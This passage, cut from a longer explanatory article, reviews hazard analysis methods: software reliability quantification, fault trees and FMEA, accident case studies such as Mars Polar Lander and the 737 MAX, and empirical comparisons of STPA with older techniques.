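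Tools have since reduced the computation needed. In *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), Basgöze, Volk and colleagues solve each dynamic subtree as a Markov model, replace it with a basic event that has the resulting probability, and use binary decision diagrams for the rest. They found this much faster than turning the whole tree into a Markov model. Their method runs in Storm, a program that calculates probabilities by exploring a model's states. Storm can also build only part of the state space and return guaranteed upper and lower bounds, which the user can tighten by adding more states (*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020). *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applied Storm to car designs after automatically simplifying the trees, but still named the growth in states as the main challenge. These methods also cannot account for events that the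 analyst left out of the tree.

### Software as a basic event

The tank's tree includes the controller's hardware but not its program. An analyst could add "program fails to send the stop command" as a basic event, but the event would need a probability, and this can't come from a wear-out rate because design errors don't wear out. Two 1993 papers argued that engineers have no sound way to estimate that probability for the most critical systems.

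In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli accept that software failures can look random, because the inputs a program gets from its surroundings are unpredictable. If each input has a probability p of triggering an error, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), the formula for a part with a constant failure rate. Software can therefore have a failure rate, but measuring a very low one takes too long.

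Suppose the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a common figure for critical aircraft systems. A program with exactly that rate would get through t hours of testing without failure with probability e^(−10⁻⁹t). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, testers need that probability to fall to 5%, so

t = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours,

or about 340,000 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. On average, a program that just met it would run for 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years.

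Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the tests enough. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Each later bug takes longer to find and makes less difference when fixed. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

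Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail on the same input with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. Knight and Leveson tested independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to make mistakes in the same places.

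Butler and Finelli also show how a long test can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini applied Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief, to the problem. For someone with no prior view, a program that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours. Demonstrating a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, unless the person already had strong grounds for confidence. A good record with similar projects isn't strong enough, because if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about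 it, the probability that it succeeds next time is 11/12. They thought that combining several kinds of evidence would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

Regulators had already worked around the problem. They certified airliner software on the basis of good development practice and set no numerical limit on the probability of errors. British nuclear guidelines did not let designers claim a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower probability had to achieve it with separate safety equipment.

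### Assigning a number anyway

The 1993 papers make a strong case against claiming 10⁻⁹ per hour for complex software from testing, but they don't rule out more modest claims. Supporting the British limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which a simulator running one filling of the tank per second could complete in a little over eight hours. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Where it is possible, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

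Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they wrote that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems, and that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the check on each output is right. For the tank, testers would have to simulate calibration as often as it happens in the plant. If they judged the outputs against the written rule, the program would pass every time it ignored both sensors and let the tank overflow.

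They also suggested estimating the probability that a program has no faults. Careful development and proof are evidence that a program is fault-free, but they provide little direct evidence of whether a flawed program fails once in a thousand hours or once in a million.

Nuclear engineers want a failure probability for software because their plant-wide risk assessments consist largely of fault trees, and the control systems in those trees are increasingly digital. In *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020) offer a method for estimating this probability for new software with little or no operating history. They use data on human error to estimate how likely developers are to make mistakes and reviewers to miss them. A Bayesian network, which links events through conditional probabilities,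 turns these estimates into a software failure probability, and a common-cause model accounts for redundant copies failing together. They demonstrated the method on a reactor trip system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

This makes the assumptions visible, so a reviewer can challenge them one at a time. But a count of likely mistakes isn't a failure probability, because one bug may cause a failure every day and another once in 5,000 years. The method needs a further estimate to convert the count into a probability, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they still had to verify the method and quantify its uncertainty. The targets have also become harder to meet. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

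The failure probability assigned to software can decide the result. If the tank's analyst gives the program a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, the total rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, and software accounts for nearly half of it. At 10⁻⁶, software accounts for less than 1% of the total. An analyst who can't justify either figure should at least report both totals.

### Uses that don't depend on the total

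Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result was so low that the agency largely gave up such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. NASA could have distrusted the overall probability and still used the analysis, because a fault tree also ranks the contributors to an accident. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past studies fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. Contributors often differed by factors of ten or more, so the ranking held despite fairly large errors in the data.

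Analysts measure an event's importance in several ways. They can calculate its share of the total, as in the tank's table, or how far the total would fall if the event could never happen, which is the most that an improvement could achieve. They can also calculate how far the total would rise if the event were certain. For example, when technicians take sensor A out of service to calibrate it, the probability of an overflow on the next filling rises to about 10⁻³, because protection then depends on B alone. That is a good reason to keep calibration short or to do it when the pump is off.

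Minimal cut sets expose single points of failure and test redundancy without any probabilities. In *Demonstration of Integrated Hazard Analysis for Digital Reactor Trip Systems*, Shorthill, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a fault tree for a reactor trip system and added software events from a list of unsafe control actions. For the protection system alone, they found 13 cut sets with only one event. They named 12 of these, all common-cause failures, eight of them in software. When they included every automatic way of tripping the reactor, the smallest cut sets had two events, and there were 52 of them. For the complete trip system, the smallest cut sets had four events.

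## Accidents caused by interaction, software requirements and wrong assumptions

The tank can overflow even when its sensors, relay, pump and program all work as their designers specified. This example is invented, so it isn't evidence of whether real accidents happen this way, or how often. Critics of FMEA and fault trees say that such accidents do happen, and that software makes them more common.

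### The argument against failure-based methods

The critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. FMEA and FTA divide a system into parts and look for ways in which the parts can fail.
2. Some accidents happen although every part meets its specification.
3. FMEA and FTA therefore miss some accidents.

Leveson makes the best-known version of this argument in *Engineering a Safer World*. One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer had just added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged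 its contents into the air, even though the program had followed its instructions exactly.

This is an example of *emergent behaviour*, which arises from how parts interact. Leveson considers safety itself an emergent property. Nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by examining one valve, because safety depends on what flows through the valve and what the rest of the plant is doing. She accepts that more reliable parts make simple electromechanical systems safer, but believes that accidents involving software usually come from flawed requirements, which may rest on a wrong assumption about the plant or fail to cover a situation.

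Other researchers hold similar views. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, describe a "systems approach" that attributes accidents to unexpected and uncontrolled relationships between a system's parts, and call it arguably the dominant view among accident researchers. *System Safety Practice* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) reports that John Knight, who ran the 27-version software experiment with Leveson, forecast that automation would keep increasing and that the interplay between engineering disciplines would become more critical.

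The second premise is hard to dispute because the reactor example alone establishes it. The first describes the textbook form of the methods better than it describes what a good analyst does. A fault tree for the tank can include two sensors under calibration if the analyst words one box the right way. The argument therefore shows that FMEA and FTA don't reliably lead analysts to this kind of accident, not that the methods can't represent it. Accidents where investigators recorded what the engineers had analysed beforehand help show how much this difference matters in practice.

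### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, on 3 December 1999 as it prepared to enter the Martian atmosphere. It should have resumed soon after landing but never did. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) names premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. To save money, the project had not provided for any transmission during the descent, so the board had no flight data to confirm this. It listed six other plausible causes but had little doubt about the main one.

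Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The program read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. Engineers knew that the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, long before landing. JPL reconstructs the likely sequence as follows:

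1. The legs unfold at about 1,500 metres. At least one sensor gives a false signal that lasts for two readings, and the program records a touchdown for that leg.
2. The false signal ends, but the program doesn't clear the record.
3. At 40 metres, the program checks whether any sensor is stuck on. The sensor now reads correctly, so it passes the check.
4. The program can now act on a touchdown. It uses the old record and shuts down the engines.
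5. The lander falls the rest of the way and hits the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would have had this effect. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, at Mars-like temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal longer than 20 milliseconds. The 2001 project corrected the program by adding one line of code that cleared the record.

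Whether every part met its specification depends on the document, because the program met the software specification but violated the requirements for the whole system. Those requirements stated that the program must not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. The rule was meant to guard against false signals but didn't mention them, and engineers left it out when they wrote the separate software specification. The sensors behaved as the engineers had already seen them behave in tests.

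The project had carried out a system-level FMECA. An obvious row for this system is "touchdown sensor stuck on", and the effect would have been harmless because the program would detect the stuck sensor and ignore it. Engineers tested that case, the program passed, and JPL reports that the result gave them some confidence in the software. A sensor that gives a false signal for a fraction of a second and then works properly needs a separate row. A competent team could have added one, especially if a member had seen the leg tests. But a team working from the system requirements would probably have listed the effect as "none, because the program ignores the sensors above 40 metres". To fill in the row correctly, someone had to know that the program kept its record of the earlier false signal.

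A fault tree came closer to catching the error. Before launch, the project had drawn fault trees only for certain mechanisms, not for the whole system. After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL brought together more than 50 senior technical experts, who built a fault tree for the lander's descent and identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, then described the software's design and testing, which left the team with no concerns. The team's final report is dated two days before the landing.

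The method had therefore led them to the right event. But a fault tree can't show what the code actually does, and they dismissed the event because they relied on an incorrect description of the program. After the loss, another fault tree led engineers to examine the code itself. They found a second error, which could have stopped the lander from switching to its backup receiver if the main one failed during the descent. Code reviews and tests had missed that error as well.

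Ordinary testing might also have saved the mission. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so no signal got through. They fixed the wiring but didn't repeat the test. An engineer discovered the error after the loss, while testing the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down.

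### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes fit the critics' argument less well, because a sensor gave false readings in both. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the relevant system before certification.

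The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. To counter this, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

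According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor among the factors that contributed to the first crash. On that flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the stabilizer moved nose-down automatically more than 20 times in six minutes. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors differed by about 59 degrees, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports four MCAS activations.

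Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it shouldn't in a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers classify how serious it would be if each of a system's functions failed or acted at the wrong time. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation as "major", a class below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving, counter it with the normal controls, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued. AirlineRatings, an aviation news site, reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds.

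Boeing tested the rating in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but didn't simulate a faulty sensor as the cause. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to recognize several problems at once instead of the single one in the simulator, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that the assessment hadn't adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts. DW reported that the Indonesian investigators also found the assumptions incorrect, but consistent with industry guidelines at the time. Other manufacturers could therefore have made the same mistake while following the guidelines.

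An FMEA would have been useful here. "Angle-of-attack sensor reads too high" is an ordinary failure mode, and an analyst who traced its effects through the aircraft would have found that it activated MCAS, shook the column and made the instruments conflict, all at the same time. A fault tree with "stabilizer moves nose-down without need" at the top would have shown that one false sensor reading was enough to cause it. But the condition was rated "major", and FMEA and FTA were compulsory only for the two higher classes, according to the Indonesian final report as quoted by AirInsight, an aviation analysis site. Because the assumption about pilots determined the rating, Boeing was not required to do the analyses most likely to cast doubt on that assumption.

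Neither method could have shown how pilots would react. A fault tree for the crash needs an AND gate that joins "MCAS activates on a false reading" to "crew does not regain control", and the analyst has to assign a probability to the second event. Suppose, for illustration, that the false reading occurs once in 100,000 flights. If one crew in 1,000 fails to regain control, the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁸ per flight. If half of them fail, it is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times higher. The tree has the same shape in both cases, so an analyst can't use it to tell which failure rate is right.

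The assumed response was possible. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same sensor fault, eventually cut off the electric trim and landed safely. But one success doesn't show that crews would reliably do this. In 2002, a joint study by the US aviation regulator and industry found that no methods were available to evaluate the probability of human error for a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB was still recommending that the regulator develop ways to test such assumptions, although the NTSB thought that better research methods probably existed by then.

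### How often requirements are at fault

Gleirscher and Nyokabi describe a review that gives a broader picture than two famous accidents can. It covers more than 370 reports on accidents and incidents, published between 2000 and 2016. They count 212 from aviation, 73 from the car industry and 60 from railways. The reports named human errors and specification errors as root causes more often than programming errors. More than 30 suggested that needless complexity had harmed safety, particularly when systems were maintained or updated incorrectly or not at all.

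This supports the critics' claim that correct code isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about FMEA and FTA. Gleirscher and Nyokabi call their observations anecdotal, with limited grounds for treating them as valid or general. The three figures add up to 345, so they don't cover all the reports. Many reports, especially from the car industry, gave little information about less obvious causes. Investigators may also find it easier to spot a pilot's mistake than a fault deep inside a program, which would make coding errors look rarer than they are.

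The comparison also counts specification errors and human errors together, although they matter differently to the argument. A specification error can cause an accident in which every part works as specified, but a human error may be a technician skipping a step, which an FMEA of the procedure could well include. The count doesn't show which analyses engineers had done on these systems or whether an FMEA table or fault tree already included the causes, so nobody can calculate from it what share of the accidents FMEA and FTA had missed.

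### A proof can rest on the same mistake

Wrong requirements are as much of a problem for mathematical proof as for FMEA and fault trees. Even if engineers had proved that the Mars Polar Lander program met its software specification, the lander would still have crashed. Trying to prove that the program met the system requirements would have revealed the error, because the program used sensor data from above 40 metres, which those requirements ruled out. Engineers could also have found the error by comparing the two documents and noticing the sentence missing from the software specification.

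Verifying the MCAS software against its specification would not have been enough to prevent the two 737 MAX accidents. Engineers could have proved that MCAS moved the stabilizer whenever the measured angle of attack passed the threshold, and it did so on both accident flights. The mistakes were relying on one sensor and expecting pilots to correct the result, and a proof about the code covers neither.

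Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Software is Infrastructure* that software should be formally verified because its failures are extremely expensive, but one of their cases shows the limits of that argument. In 2018, the British government disclosed that tens of thousands of women had not been invited to a final breast cancer screening, and estimated that between 135 and 270 of them may have had their lives shortened. The final inquiry traced the error to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it. A proof that the software followed the computer system's definition would have succeeded despite the error. Writing the rule mathematically might have helped, because it forces someone to state exactly when a woman is too old for an invitation, but that person would still have had to check the answer with the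 people running the screening programme.

Formal verification therefore shares the problem that critics find in FMEA and FTA, because it covers only the requirements and assumptions that someone has written down. In the tank example, engineers could prove that the controller follows its stop rule, but not that the pump always stops before the tank overflows. The failed proof would lead them to the overlapping calibrations if their model allowed both to happen at once.

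### The case for the existing methods

Defenders of FMEA and fault trees can reply that engineers applied the methods badly in both cases. JPL found that the Mars project had used fault tree analysis inconsistently and had too few systems engineers. The project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. Many of the developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Any method would have suffered under those conditions. The board recommended that projects draw a fault tree for the whole system, update it as the design changes, and report the results at each major review. It saw the top-down tree as a complement to the FMECA, whose detail can obscure the overall picture.

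This defence is good in principle but less convincing in practice, because a method that needs unusually careful use will often not get it. In the Mars case, a large team of experts was careful and did identify the right event, but they still needed a way to check whether the program behaved as its builders described. Defenders can fairly answer that a fault tree was never meant to provide that check, but they then concede that it needs a complement.

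A second reply is that the critics attack FMEA and FTA in isolation, whereas the aviation industry uses them after a functional hazard assessment, which, like a functional FMEA, starts from what a system is supposed to do. Boeing's team did include unintended MCAS operation in its assessment but underestimated how serious the hazard was. This rebuts the claim that traditional analysis can only identify hazards caused by broken parts, but it also shows that identifying the right hazard doesn't help much if the assumptions used to rate it are wrong.

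The strongest evidence for defenders of FMEA and fault tree analysis is the safety record. In *How did systems get so safe without adequate analysis methods?*, McDermid and Rae (2014) point out that fatal accident rates have fallen for decades in many industries. Commercial aviation, where engineers have used both methods throughout, is a prominent example. McDermid and Rae still consider the methods inadequate for modern systems, because engineers developed them for much simpler ones, and they add that industry often applies them inadequately too. The record therefore puzzles them, and they argue that explaining it would let engineers concentrate on whatever is keeping people safe.

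Critics of these methods have to take the record seriously, partly because they have long predicted trouble. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, described the safety record of critical systems as reasonably good but thought that the limits of existing methods were becoming obvious. Fifteen years later, McDermid and Rae described a long decline in fatal accidents. If hazards that the methods miss were causing a large and growing number of deaths, one would expect some sign of it in the fatal accident rates.

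But we can't tell from these rates how much FMEA and FTA improved safety. Over the same decades, industries also improved materials, training, testing and maintenance, and investigators learned from earlier accidents, so safety could have improved despite FMEA's weaknesses. The overall rate can also fall while a new kind of accident becomes more common, if older kinds decline faster. And the record comes from systems already in service, so it is weak evidence about designs that give software much more control. Safety practitioners interviewed for the research that Gleirscher and Nyokabi describe considered the available methods appropriate for their own industries, but thought these methods could easily become insufficient for highly automated systems.

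Many practitioners also want better evidence before they change methods. Underwood and Waterson interviewed 42 safety experts from ten countries about newer techniques for investigating accidents. One health and safety professional had not looked for any because "the ones I've always used have worked". This is a weak argument, because someone whose method misses a hazard may not find out for years. But 38% of the interviewees raised the need for empirical validation, which is reasonable. Studies that apply a newer technique to a past accident often report a deeper understanding of its causes, but they don't show that the technique would have found the hazard beforehand, when nobody knew which of thousands of details would matter.

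## Control-based hazard analysis and its trials against FMEA and FTA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's alternative to FMEA and fault trees, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers can apply it to a design before anything has gone wrong, so researchers can test it against the older methods on the same system. Several have done so, mostly with small samples.

### The four steps, applied to the tank

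*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) lists the four steps of STPA: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

The analysis is meant to prevent particular losses, which for the tank are an injury from caustic soda and the loss of a batch. The team doesn't need a parts list to name the hazard that could lead to these losses, liquid overflowing the rim, and turn it into a design constraint: the pump must stop before the liquid reaches the rim.

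The control structure is a diagram that shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The controller commands the relay, which runs or stops the pump, and the two sensors send readings back to the controller. The diagram also includes the technicians, because they tell the controller when a sensor is under calibration. They did not appear in the FMEA table or the first version of the fault tree.

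An *unsafe control action* is a command that is hazardous in some context. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, give the standard prompts for finding one. A controller might not give a command that is needed, might give an unsafe one, might give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might stop it too soon or apply it for too long. Here are the prompts applied to the command "keep pumping":

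| How the controller gives the command | Result |
|---|---|
| Doesn't give it when the tank is low | Tank does not fill; no overflow |
| Gives it when the tank is full | Overflow |
| Gives it too early, before anyone has drained a full tank | Overflow |
| Gives it for too long, after the liquid has reached the sensors | Overflow |

The team then asks in which circumstances the controller would do this. In the thorough version that Turner, Wheeler and colleagues describe in *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, analysts write down every combination of the controller's feedback signals and mark those in which the command is hazardous. The tank has three yes-or-no conditions (tank full, A under calibration, B under calibration), which makes eight combinations. "Keep pumping" leads to an overflow in the four where the tank is full. If all the equipment works,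 the controller's rule gives these commands:

| Sensor A | Sensor B | Command when the tank is full |
|---|---|---|
| In service | In service | Stop |
| Under calibration | In service | Stop |
| In service | Under calibration | Stop |
| Under calibration | Under calibration | Keep pumping |

The last row is the overflow in which nothing has failed.

To find the loss scenarios, the team asks why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. A stuck sensor and a welded relay both appear here, so STPA does cover broken parts. In the last row, the cause is the rule itself, which treats "no reading" the same as "not full". The team could change the rule so that the pump also stops when neither sensor is in service. It could also make the controller block a second calibration while the pump is running.

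The tank is an easy case for STPA because it has one important command and only three conditions. An analyst who left the technicians off the diagram might also have left calibration out of the table and missed the overflow. STPA makes that mistake less likely by requiring the analyst to list every input to the controller, but the result still depends on the diagram, much as a fault tree depends on the wording of its boxes. Researchers can find out how often STPA's prompts work only by testing them on people who don't already know the answer.

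### Three methods in the hands of students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared FTA, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each system was analysed once with each method. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it, and each group then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

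Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted these requirements, not hazards. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output, and calculated how many of the types each method covered.

| Average over the three systems | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

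STPA took 28 minutes longer than FTA and 22 minutes longer than FMEA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore call the two older methods more efficient, but they measured efficiency by time alone. The STPA groups found roughly 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups and 45% more than the FTA groups. They also used almost all of the 120 minutes available, so without the limit they might have taken longer and found more.

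The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant, but they come from only nine lists, three for each method. STPA covered seven percentage points more types than FMEA, a small lead compared with the variation between lists. The article's text makes this lead look larger by reporting the medians for FMEA (60%) and FTA (30%) as averages.

The three shares in the first row of the table add up to 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement on the same system, or the researchers counted a requirement again each time another group found it. Either way, 44% is STPA's share of the requirements the students wrote down, not of the requirements the systems needed. Nobody knew that full set, so a dangerous case that all three groups missed would not change the scores.

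The choice of measure probably helped STPA. An unsafe control action turns almost word for word into a software requirement, such as "the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving". A fault tree covers only its top event, so a group would need several trees to cover the whole controller. The researchers also took some of their requirement types from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. A count of single points of failure might have favoured FMEA.

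Only five of the students had any background in safety analysis. The experiment therefore shows less about professionals, who have usually had years of practice with FMEA and none with STPA. But it makes the comparison fairer, because nearly everyone was a beginner at all three methods. The students saw no significant difference in how easy the methods were to use or understand, so confusion doesn't seem to explain the extra time they spent on STPA.

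### Two analysts and one car

STPA had almost no advantage over FMEA when experienced analysts did the work. Sulaman and colleagues compared the two methods on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher analysed the system with STPA. A second, with 20 years of industrial experience, then analysed it with FMEA from the same documents, without seeing the STPA results. They identified 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, and the two analyses took about the same time.

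The article's text reports that nine hazards were unique to STPA, but its table matching the two lists shows 11. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two rows of the FMEA, so 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA hazards. Both methods found 11 of the table's 30 distinct hazards, STPA alone found another 11, and FMEA alone found the remaining eight.

Some of the hazards that only one method found were predictable. Only STPA identified unnecessary automatic braking, which follows directly from its prompt about giving an unsafe command. Only FMEA identified a brake actuator that fails to hand control back to the driver and an attacker who imitates a measuring device. The attacker probably owes more to the analyst than to the method, since neither method prompts for attackers. Both methods found many software hazards, contrary to the claim that FMEA can't find them. STPA's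 clearest advantage was its list of causes, which covered delayed and corrupted messages in more detail, while some FMEA entries were little more than "software failure".

Each method had a single analyst, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the analyst, which can be large. When Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams use the same method on the same process, only 20% of the failures appeared on both lists. Sulaman's analysts used different methods and agreed on 11 of 30, or 37%. The processes were too different for a strict comparison, but analysts using the same method can differ at least as much as analysts using different ones. A project that can afford a second analysis would probably benefit from it, whichever method the second team used.

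### Practitioners' opinions

Researchers have also compared the methods by whether engineers would want to use them. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to automatic emergency braking. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variation in one activity can disturb others. They evaluated the methods using a theory of why people accept new technology, and discussed combining the methods. This approach can help a company predict which method its staff will accept, but a popular method may still miss hazards.

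Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, held three one-day workshops in 2021 with eight or nine people from the industry at each. The subjects were driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely controlled coal plant. Participants spent 75 minutes on each of four methods: a general hazard identification session (HAZID), FMECA, STPA, and Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), which looks at how operators make decisions. The methods turned up similar information, and none was clearly the best. Participants rated them out of five:

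| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The effectiveness ratings can't establish a ranking of the methods. They differ by only a quarter of a point and come from two of the three workshops, with 17 participants in total, because nobody collected the final survey at the other. Each workshop also used the methods in the same order, with HAZID first, when people were fresh, and STPA last, when they were tired but had already discussed the system for most of a day.

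The comments are more useful. Many participants found FMECA hard to apply to interactions between people and machines, and they liked STPA's control diagram because it gave the group a shared picture of the system. Hassall and colleagues suggest drawing that diagram first and then using it to choose the rows of an FMECA. Trying this takes little effort, and a team that prefers its existing worksheet can keep it.

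### Who runs the trials

The strongest results for STPA come from people with ties to the method. Sulaman and colleagues describe a comparison on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA identified every cause in the official fault tree analysis and others in software and system design. In another comparison, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. Leveson co-authored both studies. Sulaman and colleagues note that the people who had previously compared STPA with bottom-up methods such as FMEA had invented STPA or helped develop it.

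The findings could still be right, and anyone can check whether the official documents contain the 19 requirements. But experts in a method will get more out of it than an ordinary project team, and an analyst who starts after the official analysis is finished can learn from that analysis. The independent comparisons found smaller differences. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner are independent of Leveson, though one of the people who piloted their experiment was developing software for STPA.

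None of these trials had an agreed list of true hazards, so none could measure how many each method missed. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones. This is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which hazards are relevant. Researchers could plant known flaws in a realistic design, such as the tank's calibration rule, and see which teams found them. They could also use a system with a long service record and withhold the accident reports until the teams had finished. Either study would cost far more than a day with students, because each method would need several professional teams.

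### Six methods for nuclear control systems

US electricity companies had a practical reason to look for better methods. In a transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, told the regulator's advisers that plants were installing digital controls that ran well for a year and then shut the plant down unexpectedly. Engineers sometimes discovered afterwards that their FMEA had missed or misunderstood the failure mode. In other cases, every component had worked as intended, but the system as a whole had still done the wrong thing.

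EPRI therefore tried six methods on digital control systems: FMEA by function, FMEA by component, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis, which maps a system's measurements and processes to its goals. It judged purpose graph analysis the furthest from practical use. FMEA by component was the most common method in the industry, but EPRI's project manager, Ray Torok, said it was "not so good" for hazards that don't involve failures and had not been designed for them.

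The advisers disagreed about how useful these FMEAs were. One had read many of them without finding anything especially useful, because most low-level faults in a redundant system have only local effects. The committee's consultant, Myron Hecht, replied that a well-done FMEA with no surprises is reassuring, since it confirms that the design detects each fault and recovers from it. Both could be right, since an FMEA is good evidence that redundancy works as intended against single failures but a poor way to discover what else could go wrong.

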